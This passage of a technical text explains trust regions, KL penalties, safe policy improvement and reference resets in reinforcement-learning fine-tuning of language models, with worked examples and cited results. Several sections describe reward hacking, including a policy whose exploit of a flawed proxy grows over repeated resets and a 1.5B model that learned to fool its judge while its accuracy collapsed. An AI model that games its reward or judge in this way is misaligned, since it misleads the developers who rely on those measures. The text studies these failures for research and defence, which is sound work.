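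If each round chooses the policy that maximises the right-hand side, the reward never falls, since keeping the old policy gives a guaranteed gain of zero. This guarantee requires exact advantages, but in practice a neural network estimates them from samples. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that conservative policy iteration still has no version that works with such approximations and keeps its guarantee at every step.

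### The limits people use

Keeping the KL divergence at or below 2α² guarantees a total variation distance of at most α. In the example above, this limit is about five millionths of a nat. Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty from the theory would make steps very small, so their practical algorithm, TRPO, uses a fixed KL limit that the developer chooses. It also averages the divergence over recorded situations, because nobody can check every possible one. TRPO computes a promising direction, starts with the longest step that the limit seems to allow, and shortens it if necessary until the predicted gain is positive and the measured divergence is within the limit. Without this last check, the algorithm occasionally took a step that ruined the policy.

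In the PPO experiments described earlier, Schulman and colleagues tried KL targets of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 nats per update. The 0.01 target did best, and it is about 2,000 times the limit from the theory.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved that a limit δ on the average divergence has a guarantee of its own. One update can lower the total reward by at most

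√(2δ)·γε / (1−γ)²

where ε is now the new policy's largest average advantage in any situation. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the formula allows a loss of 1,400. The total reward could not change by more than 100 in that case, so the guarantee is empty. The argument for steps of this size is that they usually work.

PPO's clipping, which stops rewarding changes in probability beyond about 20%, takes even less computation. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) proves that clipping has the same effect on each update as a KL penalty whose strength differs from sample to sample and changes abruptly at the edge of the allowed range. The two versions produced indistinguishable training curves on five simulated robot tasks.

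Clipping removes the incentive to move a policy beyond the clipping range, but it does not pull the policy back, and updates for other samples can still push it out of that range. Clipping therefore does not strictly limit KL divergence or, as *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) notes, the probability ratio. PPO's success is also weaker evidence for clipping than it seems. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that implementation details mattered more to that success than clipping did.

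### Trust regions for language models

For a language model, each token is a choice, and a long response contains thousands of tokens. The reward usually comes at the end and isn't discounted, so γ is 1 and 1/(1−γ) is infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* rederives the bound for responses of T tokens and gets a penalty of 2ξT(T−1)α², where ξ is the largest possible absolute value of the reward. If a response has 4,096 tokens and ξ is 1, keeping the penalty to 0.1 lets the new policy choose differently on about one token in 18,000.

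Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that the classical bound is too loose to be useful at this length. If the divergence is at most 0.0001 nats at every token, the bound on the error is 1,677, for a reward between 0 and 1. They prove tighter bounds that grow more slowly with length. The best of these is 8.2 in the same case, or 4.1 if the developer also measures the total variation distance directly. Both still exceed the maximum reward, so a useful guarantee at this length would need much smaller steps.

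These bounds also depend on the token where the policies differ most, and that difference may not show up in an average. In an example from Li and colleagues, the two policies are 1 nat apart in one context and identical everywhere else. If that context comes up once in a million responses, the average divergence is a millionth of a nat. Dangerous requests are also rare, so a policy could completely change how it answers them while its average divergence stayed well within the limit.

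*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* shows that PPO's clipping can block small changes to the policy and allow large ones, because it limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If a rare token goes from 0.001% to 0.1%, PPO clips the change because the probability has risen a hundredfold, although this affects only one choice in a thousand. PPO allows a common token to fall from 99% to 80%, a ratio of 0.81, although the policy now chooses differently almost a fifth of the time. The paper proposes blocking updates according to how much probability has moved instead.

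The same paper tests whether trust regions are needed when training uses very small learning rates, around one in a million. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach a perfect score. Methods with no trust region improved for a while and then collapsed. Part of the cause was that one program wrote the responses and another trained the model, and the two computed slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. This mismatch grew during training. The mismatch also grew, and training collapsed, when the researchers used a trust region but measured it from recomputed probabilities instead of those that had produced the responses.

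Most of the damage came from at most 0.5% of the updates. These cut the probability of a token by more than 50 percentage points because it had appeared in a low-scoring response. Blocking only these updates kept training stable, but blocking only cuts of more than 80 points did not. In practice, a trust region for a language model works mainly by stopping a few very large changes. The experiment is not evidence that the remaining updates are safe in any sense beyond keeping training stable.

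Several recent methods try to enforce a real limit. *TROLL* (2025) moves the probabilities for each token back inside a KL limit whenever an update takes them outside it. *BandPO* (2026) still clips, but adjusts the allowed range to the token's probability. Li and colleagues leave a whole response out of the update if any of its tokens exceeds the limit, since one bad token can distort the estimate for everything after it. The theorem needs the limit to hold in every context, but they check only the contexts that appear in the sampled responses.

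### Staying near two policies at once

When training combines clipping with a KL penalty towards the original reference, the policy must stay in the overlap between two regions. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, point out that this overlap shrinks as training moves away from the start. They put both distances into one objective:

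E_π[A(y)] − β·[ w·KL(π‖π_0) + (1−w)·KL(π‖π_t) ]

Here π_0 is the original reference, π_t is the current policy, A(y) is how far a response's reward exceeds the average for its request, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The best next policy is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_0(y)^w · π_t(y)^(1−w) · exp(A(y)/β)

This is the formula for a single reference, except that the reference is now a blend of the two policies and changes as π_t changes.

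He and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with two versions that use this objective, on a helpfulness test of 1,000 requests. A language model judge preferred ordinary PPO's responses to the original model's 81% of the time, and preferred the two new versions' responses to the original model's 88% and 90% of the time. The new versions also earned more reward at the same KL divergence from the original model.

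Under this formula, if the reward stays the same, repeated updates bring the policy toward π_0(y)·exp(r(y)/(wβ)), up to a constant, which is the solution to an ordinary KL penalty of strength wβ. With β = 1 and w = 0.1, the policy approaches the same solution as ordinary training with a penalty of 0.1. The weight on the original reference therefore still limits how far the policy can move in total, while the weight on the current policy only slows it down. Ordinary training could in theory reach the same endpoints, so the improvement that He and colleagues measured must come from what happens during training. With w = 0 there is no endpoint, and the policy keeps moving as long as training continues.

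### Rules for accepting a step

A distance limit restricts harmless and harmful changes alike, so researchers have also proposed rules based on a step's predicted effects. Achiam and colleagues give the policy a cost as well as a reward, and limit its expected total cost. Each update maximises the predicted reward among nearby policies whose predicted cost is within the limit. On simulated robots, the method raised the reward and mostly stayed within the cost limits.

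The predicted cost also comes from the old policy's records, so the true cost can exceed the limit. The possible excess has the same formula as the loss of reward above, with advantages in cost replacing ε, so it is just as large at ordinary step sizes. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that adds this possible excess to the predicted cost, so it never breaks the limit if the starting policy is within it. They do not use this update because its steps could be very small.

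The method also assumes that the cost signal measures the harm that matters. An engineer can measure a robot's speed or its distance from a wall, but a chatbot's cost usually comes from a learned cost model, which is only a proxy for harm.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose a lowest acceptable performance and an error probability δ. Their algorithm returns a policy below that level with probability at most δ. The held-out test for harm by Chittepu and colleagues, described earlier, has the same form. The algorithm's guarantee covers a single use. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original figure of 2δ, noting that the error probability may reach kδ over k uses.

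Such tests are difficult when developers cannot try the new policy before release, because they have to reuse the old policy's records, weighting each one by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a proof that the data required grow exponentially with the number of consecutive choices. Suppose small changes spread evenly over a 4,096-token response add up to a KL divergence of 2 nats. About 60 old responses then carry as much information as one response from the new policy. At 20 nats, about 5 × 10^17 old responses are needed to match one new response.

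With language models, a developer can usually run the new model privately and judge its responses directly, so reweighting is unnecessary. This still assumes that the judge is right and that the test requests resemble those users will send.

Laroche and colleagues limit changes action by action, for cases where the developer has only a fixed set of records. Their method counts how often each action appears in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action in that situation. The method can change the other probabilities to improve the policy. A higher threshold gives a stronger guarantee but leaves less room for improvement.

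Without this fallback, guarantees need enormous amounts of data. One of Laroche and colleagues' tests uses a grid of 25 cells with four possible moves and γ = 0.95. If the total reward is at most 1, an earlier theorem requires about 8 million records of every move in every cell to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the new policy is at most 0.1 worse than the old one. In experiments with 100,000 repetitions, their method beat the alternatives on both the overall average and the average of the worst 1% of runs.

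A variant lets the new policy use a little-tested action less often, but never more often, than the old policy did. It loses the formal guarantee but was even safer in the experiments. For a single choice, the rule caps the density ratio at 1 for these actions, so their total expected harm cannot rise, however harmful they are. The previous section's quantilizer applies the same cap to every action, whereas this rule applies its strictest cap to the actions the developer knows least about.

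The method needs situations that repeat. A language model almost never sees the same long context twice, so nearly every count would be 0 or 1, and the new policy would copy the old one almost everywhere. Laroche and colleagues built a neural-network version that estimates counts from similar situations. Applied to a language model, it would depend on a learned measure of similarity, and it could fail on a request that looks familiar but needs a different answer.

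### Letting the limit grow

A fixed limit may be too strict in one part of training and too loose in another. Numerical optimisation has a standard way to adjust it, which is to take a step and compare the actual improvement with the predicted one:

ratio = actual gain / predicted gain

In a typical version, the trust region shrinks if the ratio is below 1/4, and doubles if the ratio is above 3/4 and the step reached the edge of the region. The method undoes any step that makes things worse. In the example of the two-sentence reply, the ratio is 1 − 6α. If a developer tries larger and larger steps from the same starting policy, the ratio is 0.94 at α = 0.01, 0.88 at 0.02 and 0.76 at 0.04, so the region doubles each time. At α = 0.08, close to the best possible step of 0.083, the ratio is 0.52 and the region stays the same size.

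The rule depends on an accurate measure of actual gain. If the developer uses the proxy reward for both the predicted and the actual gain, a policy that exploits the proxy will improve just as predicted, and the region will grow while the true reward falls. The developer therefore has to measure the actual gain with a judgement that training did not use. A cautious step also produces only a small gain, which is hard to tell from noise.

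The KL-penalty version of PPO uses a simpler rule. If an update moves the policy less than two-thirds of the target divergence, the penalty is halved for the next update, and if it moves the policy more than one and a half times the target, the penalty is doubled. This keeps updates near the target, but the rule includes no test of whether the target was a good choice.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm that gradually expands a set of safe options. It starts from at least one option that the developer already knows to be safe. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the measurements so far to estimate a range of plausible values for each option. SafeOpt adds an untested option to the safe set only if a nearby safe option has enough safety margin, given how quickly safety can change between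 them. It then tests options within the set that might be the best or might allow the set to grow.

Suppose a developer uses this approach to choose n for the rice chatbot's best-of-n sampling, with a limit of 5% on dangerous replies. The developer assumes, correctly in this case, that each extra draw adds at most one percentage point. Tests at n = 1 put the rate at 1%, give or take 0.2 points. The rate at n = 4 can therefore be at most 4.2%, so the developer adds n = 4 to the safe set. Tests at n = 4 put the rate at 3.9%, again within 0.2 points, so the rate at n = 5 might be as high as 5.1%, and the developer doesn't add it yet. More tests at n = 4 bring the highest plausible rate below 4%, and the developer adds n = 5, which has a true rate of 4.9%. The developer never tries n = 6, which would exceed the limit.

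Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt finds the best option it can reach safely, though it may miss a better one beyond an unsafe region. They tested it on film recommendations and on therapeutic spinal cord stimulation, where an unsafe trial could hurt a patient. Such methods usually handle at most 10 to 20 adjustable settings, so they might tune a language model's penalty strength or number of samples, but not its billions of parameters.

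The assumption about how quickly safety can change is also hard to justify. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* points out that most current methods make this assumption through an additional, critical setting. The table in the first section shows how an estimate of this rate could fail. As β falls from 4 to 1, the chance of the dangerous reply rises from 2% to 12%, or about 3 percentage points per unit of β. Between β = 1 and β = 0.5 it rises to 59%, which is about 28 times as steep. A developer who had estimated the slope from β = 4 to β = 1 would have certified β = 0.5 much too soon.

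One version of the assumption always holds when harm is a probability. That probability cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over complete responses. Suppose the limit on the harm rate is 2% and tests show that the current policy's rate is at most 1.2%. Any policy within a distance of 0.008 is then safe by the same measure of harm, whatever its new responses are. But such a policy gives a different response at most 0.8% of the time, so replacing nearly all of the chatbot's responses would take at least 125 steps, with a new test after each one.

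## Moving the reference to the improved policy

A penalty for diverging from a fixed reference policy eventually stops a policy from moving further away, however small its steps are. Developers can remove this limit with a reference reset, which replaces the reference policy with the current policy during training. The penalty then applies only to divergence since the last reset, so the policy can keep improving, but it can also keep exploiting the same flaw in the reward.

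### When to move the reference

The simplest method is a hard reset, which copies the trained policy's parameters into the reference after a fixed number of training steps. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, compared this with a soft update, which moves the reference a little after every step:

new reference parameters = α · policy parameters + (1 − α) · old reference parameters

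A small α makes the reference trail far behind the policy. In many of the experiments α was 0.6, so the original parameters kept only about 1% of their weight after five updates, and the penalty measured little more than the policy's change over the last few steps.

Other methods reset the reference when training meets certain conditions. NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) did so when progress stalled or test scores fell. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generation models, resets the reference when the KL term passes a threshold, or after 100 training steps if that comes sooner. It also applies the penalty to only some samples, starting with the most uncertain 10%.

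Elastic Reset, a related method, resets the policy instead of the reference. It keeps a running average of the policy's parameters, periodically replaces the policy with that average, and restarts the average from the original model. This pulls the policy back towards its starting point, whereas resetting the reference lets the policy move further from it.

### Where repeated resets lead

Suppose that training finds the exact optimum in every round and the reward r never changes. The first round starts from the original reference π_0 and ends at

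π_1(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

The second round uses π_1 as its reference, so it multiplies by the same factor again:

π_2(y) ∝ π_1(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( 2r(y)/β )

After i rounds the result is

π_i(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( i·r(y)/β ) = π_0(y) · exp( r(y) / (β/i) )

The policy after i rounds is the solution to a single run from the original reference with penalty strength β/i. If β differs between rounds, 1/β for the equivalent single run is the sum of the 1/β values from each round.

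The result of a single round can be misleading, as the rice chatbot shows. After one round at β = 4, the chatbot gives the dangerous reply 2% of the time. Four such rounds lead to the policy for β = 1, which gives it 12% of the time, and eight lead to the policy for β = 0.5, which gives it 59% of the time. The developer keeps β at 4 throughout, but each reset of the reference weakens the penalty on the total change.

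Soft updates also shrink the effective penalty towards zero as training continues, but more slowly than hard resets. Suppose the developer updates the reference by averaging its log-probabilities with the policy's. In simple models whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, up to a constant, this is the same as averaging parameters. If each round reaches its optimum before the reference moves a fraction α of the way to the policy, the policy after i rounds matches the result of a single run with penalty coefficient β/(1 + α(i − 1)). With α = 0.5, nine rounds give the same policy as five rounds of hard resets.

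### An exploit that grows in small steps

Suppose a policy has three possible responses. An ordinary response has a starting probability of 0.90, a good one 0.0999, and one that exploits a flaw in the reward 0.0001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −10. With β = 1 and a hard reset after every round, the exact solutions are:

| Round | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | KL from previous policy (nats) | KL from original (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
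|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90.0% | 9.99% | 0.01% | – | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 76.8% | 23.2% | 0.06% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 54.8% | 44.9% | 0.33% | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 30.5% | 68.1% | 1.4% | 0.12 | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 13.5% | 82.0% | 4.5% | 0.10 | 1.74 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 5.0% | 82.7% | 12% | 0.08 | 2.48 | 1.07 | −0.40 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 70.1% | 28% | 0.10 | 3.55 | 1.27 | −2.13 |
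| 7 | 0.4% | 47.5% | 52% | 0.13 | 5.18 | 1.52 | −4.74 |
| 8 | 0.1% | 25.1% | 75% | 0.11 | 6.90 | 1.75 | −7.23 |

The true reward peaks at round 3, while the proxy reward rises throughout. No step exceeds 0.13 nats, and the most harmful steps are about the same size as the helpful ones. The eight steps add up to 0.83 nats, but the final policy is 6.9 nats from the original.

Each round multiplies the exploit's odds by about 2.7 relative to the good response and by about 7.4 relative to the ordinary one. In the first round the exploit becomes six times as likely but is still so rare that its term adds only about 0.001 nats to the divergence. Almost all of the divergence early on comes from the useful shift from ordinary responses to good ones.

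With a fixed reference and β = 1, the policy would stay at round 1 however long training lasted, and the exploit would never exceed 0.06%. The true reward would also stay at 0.23, less than half its value at round 3. The number of resets therefore determines how strictly the original reference limits the policy, and a developer who doesn't know the true reward can't tell that three is best. The result would change if the developer corrected the reward between rounds.

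### Coverage collapse under a fixed reference

Resetting the reference can have an advantage over simply weakening the penalty, because real training moves through many intermediate policies and can get stuck on the way if the reference stays fixed.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, analyse this problem in terms of coverage, meaning how readily a policy produces the best-scoring responses when sampled. They measure it by the expected number of samples needed to get one, averaged over requests:

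C = average over requests of 1 / (probability of a best-scoring response)

A lower C means better coverage. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the original policy's C is at most 6, so a handful of samples would usually include a best-scoring response. They then train the policy with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The average reward rises at every step, but early in training the best response becomes extremely rare. To get within ε of the highest possible reward, the policy must pass through a stage where C is exponentially large in 1/√ε, and the number of training steps needed grows at least as fast.

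Neither noise nor interference between responses causes this coverage collapse, because the algorithm has exact gradients and every response has its own parameter. A KL penalty towards the original policy does not prevent the collapse at any strength. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to end up near the maximum, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back strongly only after the best response has become very rare.

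The cause is that REINFORCE learns from each response in proportion to how often the policy gives it. When each response has its own parameter and there is no penalty, a training step changes that parameter in proportion to

π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward )

At the start of the three-response example, this is about 0.09 for the good response and 0.0002 for the exploit. The good response's parameter therefore rises about 470 times as fast, even though the exploit scores higher. The exploit's probability rises to about 0.017% by the time the policy gives the good response half the time. It then falls to about 0.003% as the good response reaches 99%, because the good response takes probability from every other response.

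This training has failed by the proxy's measure, because the policy has almost stopped producing the highest-scoring response. But the average true reward is about 0.99, much better than in any round in the table. Because the optimisation was slow and imperfect, the policy did not learn to exploit a flaw in the proxy, as it would have under exact optimisation.

### The theorem about resets

Huang and colleagues prove that reference resets can prevent coverage collapse. Their method uses a strong penalty in each round, trains until the policy is close to that round's exact solution, and then resets the reference. If there are T rounds and each ends close enough to its exact solution, the final policy's average reward is below the maximum by at most

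β · log(2C) / T

where C is now the coverage of the original policy. For most requests, every policy along the way also gives a best-scoring response at least half as often as the original did.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, C is 6 and β is 1. After 100 rounds, the average reward is within 0.025 of the maximum, and the coverage guarantee holds for at least 79% of requests. Solving all 100 rounds exactly gives the same policy as solving a single run at β = 0.01, but the stronger penalty makes each round much easier to solve. However, the theorem requires each round to end within about 5 × 10⁻⁸ nats of its exact solution.

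To show that an algorithm can meet such a condition, Huang and colleagues study policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features of the request and response. For these policies, a simplified version of PPO with resets needs a number of training steps that grows roughly as 1/ε³. In a case they construct, REINFORCE with a fixed reference needs exponentially many. They note that developers often take only one to four gradient steps in each inner loop, and their theory suggests that developers should solve each round more fully. Real language models are more complicated than these policies, and the theory doesn't cover tasks with many rounds of interaction.

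The theorem assumes that the reward is correct, so the "best" response is whichever one scores highest. In the three-response example, the exploit scores highest. Resets keep it common enough for training to find, and training then makes it more common. Developers who use resets to preserve rare, excellent responses should expect them to preserve rare, high-scoring mistakes too.

### Resets with a flawed reward

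Resets have nevertheless improved the true reward in experiments with flawed rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, reports tests on summarising Reddit posts. Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers used a reward model in place of human judgement. Theirs had 8 billion parameters, and they trained proxy reward models on its preferences between about 278,000 pairs of summaries. They then trained policies against the proxies, with and without a reset every 200 steps, and tuned the penalty strength separately for each method.

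The table gives the share of cases in which the large reward model preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's reference summary.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Pythia and Qwen are families of open language models. Resetting the reference to the improved policy raised the smaller Pythia model's win rate by about 16 percentage points, enough to beat the larger Pythia model trained with a fixed reference. It did not raise the larger Qwen model's win rate.

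Ackermann and colleagues also checked the identity directly. They compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, a fivefold difference that the resets should offset after about 1,200 training steps. By then the two policies had similar proxy rewards, as the identity predicts, but the policy trained with resets had a clearly higher true reward, which no fixed value of β matched.

Ackermann and colleagues then tried keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty to β/i in round i. This schedule has the same exact solution as resetting the reference every round. It did better than a constant penalty but worse than resets. They think resets do better because the penalty then keeps the policy near the good region found in the previous round, whereas a weaker penalty towards the original reference lets it drift away.

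### Flat and sharp maxima

They explain this by the shape of the proxy reward around the policy. A small change in the policy lowers the score a lot at a sharp maximum but barely changes it at a flat one. A sharp maximum is suspicious because two responses that mean almost the same thing should have similar true rewards. A proxy that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one.

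Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the proxy's error. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses differ by at most D, but for a fraction P of the response pairs that the policy produces, the responses are similar and the proxy's scores differ by more than K, where K is larger than D. The proxy's loss in predicting preferences then exceeds the best possible loss by at least

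2 · ( σ(K) − σ(D) )² · P

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts a difference in reward into the probability of a preference. With K = 2 and D = 0.5, the bound is about 0.13·P. A model that treats every comparison as a coin toss has a loss of 0.69, so the error matters only if such pairs are fairly common.

In a run with resets, the gradient (the slope used to update the parameters) became steep after each reset, and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the policy settled into a flatter region, and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own responses. The next round then started from that region. Reaching it requires training to continue after the reward has stopped improving. Longer rounds generally did better, although rounds of 400 steps took too much compute to use routinely.

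The argument also has gaps. The proof covers continuous actions with normally distributed noise, while a language model chooses discrete tokens. A proxy can have a flat region where it is consistently wrong, and a policy that settled there would look stable while exploiting the proxy. In the three-response example, the exploit gets a constant, inflated score, so avoiding sharp maxima would not necessarily remove it.

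### Penalising the gradient directly

If the benefit comes from flatness, training can aim for flatness without moving the reference. Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularization, which replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the gradient. The algorithm computes the gradient, temporarily moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, and computes it again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows which way to move to make the slope gentler. In one of their maths tasks, this raised the time for each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

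They compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, using GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and Qwen models as the policies. The table again gives win rates against reference responses.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
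| KL penalty, reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Here resets made almost no difference at the two smaller sizes, and at 3B they were 3.6 points worse than an ordinary KL penalty. The large gains on summaries therefore don't carry over to every task.

The researchers also repeated the process for the 1.5B model three times, each time with a different starting model and reward model. Resets did worse than the fixed reference in two repetitions (22.3% against 25.1%, and 27.1% against 27.6%) but better in the third (42.4% against 38.5%), which had the most accurate reward model. Three repetitions are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that resets help most when the reward is already fairly reliable, which is when developers need the least protection from errors in it.

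Gradient regularization gave larger gains when a small language model judged answers to maths problems. With no penalty, a 1.5B policy learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. The gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the judge, so its size might be a warning sign.

### Resets without a reward model

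Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It scores each response y as β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and trains the policy to score the preferred response in each pair above the rejected one. If the preferred response leads by m, the pair's influence on training is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). This factor falls from 0.5 at the start, when the policy and the reference are identical, to about 0.02 when the lead reaches 4.

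Resetting the reference makes it identical to the policy again, so every lead returns to zero and each pair regains its full influence. The policy then learns from the same comparisons as if they were new evidence, which is the DPO version of applying the same reward in every round.

Gorbatovski and colleagues call their version of DPO with a moving reference TR-DPO, where TR stands for trust region. They wanted to address a known fault in DPO, which often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. The lost probability goes to responses that appear nowhere in the data and that nobody has judged. They suggest that as the preferred responses' leads over the rejected ones grow, the training objective flattens out and this drift becomes hard to reverse. In a small artificial task, DPO shifted probability to unseen sequences, and TR-DPO shifted it back to preferred ones.

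TR-DPO had mixed results against DPO on real tasks. GPT-4 compared their outputs on 500 test cases for each setting. With a 2.8B Pythia model trained on helpful and harmless dialogue, the soft update won 42.4% of comparisons and lost 32.4%. With a 6.9B model on the same task, it won 35.0% and lost 40.6%, while hard resets every 512 steps came out slightly ahead. On summaries with a 12B model, both the soft update and hard resets lost slightly more often than they won.

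The gains were clearer for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following general instructions, was 18.2% with DPO, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard resets. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figure from an earlier paper whose set-up they copied. The gain was only 2 to 3 points for a version of the model that already had instruction training.

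Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured how response quality changed with KL divergence from the original model. GPT-4 scored responses to 150 provocative requests on qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. At small divergences the methods did about equally well. At larger ones DPO's quality declined, while TR-DPO's reached a higher peak and declined less. Lowering β in ordinary DPO did not give the same result, which agrees with what Ackermann and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. But when Ackermann and colleagues ran TR-DPO on their own summarisation task, it scored within two points of DPO for all four models. They suggest that without a reward model, the score has no sharp maxima for resets to avoid.

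### Resets in large training runs

Several developers of reasoning models have used resets, mostly with rewards that a program can check. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes an early version for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. After a round of training, its developers updated the reward model on the policy's new responses, made the current policy the reference, and continued. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes periodically replacing the reference with the latest policy while training a later reasoning model.

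The Kimi K1.5 and K2 models, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used resets in a different form, which Huang and colleagues analyse. The exact solution for one round can be rearranged as

β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) = r(y) − β·log Z

Training can therefore adjust a policy's log ratios until they match the right-hand side, with no explicit KL penalty. Kimi's method uses the policy just before each round as π_ref, and it replaces β·log Z with the average reward of sampled responses, which is easier to estimate. In the first round of the three-response example, the average reward is 0.10 and the exact value is 0.16. Using the average biases the result towards the reference. Huang and colleagues show that a stronger penalty keeps the error small but requires more rounds.

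*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from the ProRL project, gives the most detailed public account of resets. The team started from a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that already imitated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, which took about 16,000 GPU hours. Programs scored every answer, so the reward was hard to exploit.

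Training took eight runs. Towards the end of the first, the scores on separate validation problems became unstable and fell. When the researchers continued that run, the score on programming contests dropped sharply. They instead copied a recent version of the policy into the reference and cleared the optimizer's state, the record of past gradients used to choose updates. The policy then kept improving in the second run with the same settings.

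It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from moving the reference, because later runs also changed other things. The third run added instruction-following problems, and the model began repeating its answers without stopping, so the researchers penalized responses that did not end properly. During the sixth and seventh runs, they reset the reference twice more and doubled the number of responses sampled for each problem. The final run allowed longer responses. Even the clean comparison after the first run combined a new reference with a fresh optimizer.

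Liu and colleagues say they needed resets because the KL term increasingly dominated training and left little room for improvement. Ackermann and colleagues object that, if so, a smaller penalty from the start would have worked as well as resets, but it did not in their summarisation experiments. Huang and colleagues' explanation avoids this objection because, in their theory, a weak penalty towards the original policy allows coverage to collapse.

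Resetting after a stall is riskier when the reward is flawed. A sudden rise in KL divergence can mean that the penalty is holding back useful progress or that the policy has found an exploit. A reset removes the restraint in both cases. Liu and colleagues partly guarded against this by watching scores on problems outside the training set, but they used automatic checks of correctness, which would not reveal other changes in behaviour.

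### Can training exceed the base model?

Resets let a policy move further from the original reference, but researchers disagree about whether such training produces new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that it usually does not. It reports that when models were trained on problems with checkable answers, the original model could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. The range of problems a model could solve at all often narrowed as training continued. Six popular algorithms gave similar results, and none came close to using everything the original model could do. Training on a stronger model's answers (distillation) could add new patterns of reasoning.

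A model can improve on average while this range narrows. Suppose the original model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. But the chance of solving the harder problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 2.5%.

The ProRL paper takes the opposite position in its title, *Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language Models*. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu and colleagues report large gains, including 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. But these are gains in the average score for single responses, which would rise whether training had created an ability or made an existing one more reliable. Some of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, since the original model often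 put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets. On several of the harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made no meaningful progress, and the researchers thought it might lack the reasoning skills or background knowledge.

The formula for the optimal policy supports part of each view. It only reweights responses that the reference can already produce, and resets don't change that. But it also raises the probability of a correct answer on every problem where the original model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so it doesn't predict that the range of solvable problems will narrow. The narrowing must come from imperfections in training, such as coverage collapse or interference between problems.

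Ackermann and colleagues saw a mild version of this in a 1.5B model trained on mathematics problems with no penalty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest problems but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. With gradient regularization, both rose. Better training methods might therefore prevent the narrowing without giving the model anything new. Huang and colleagues claim only this much for resets, and leave open when training can do more than amplify what the original model does.

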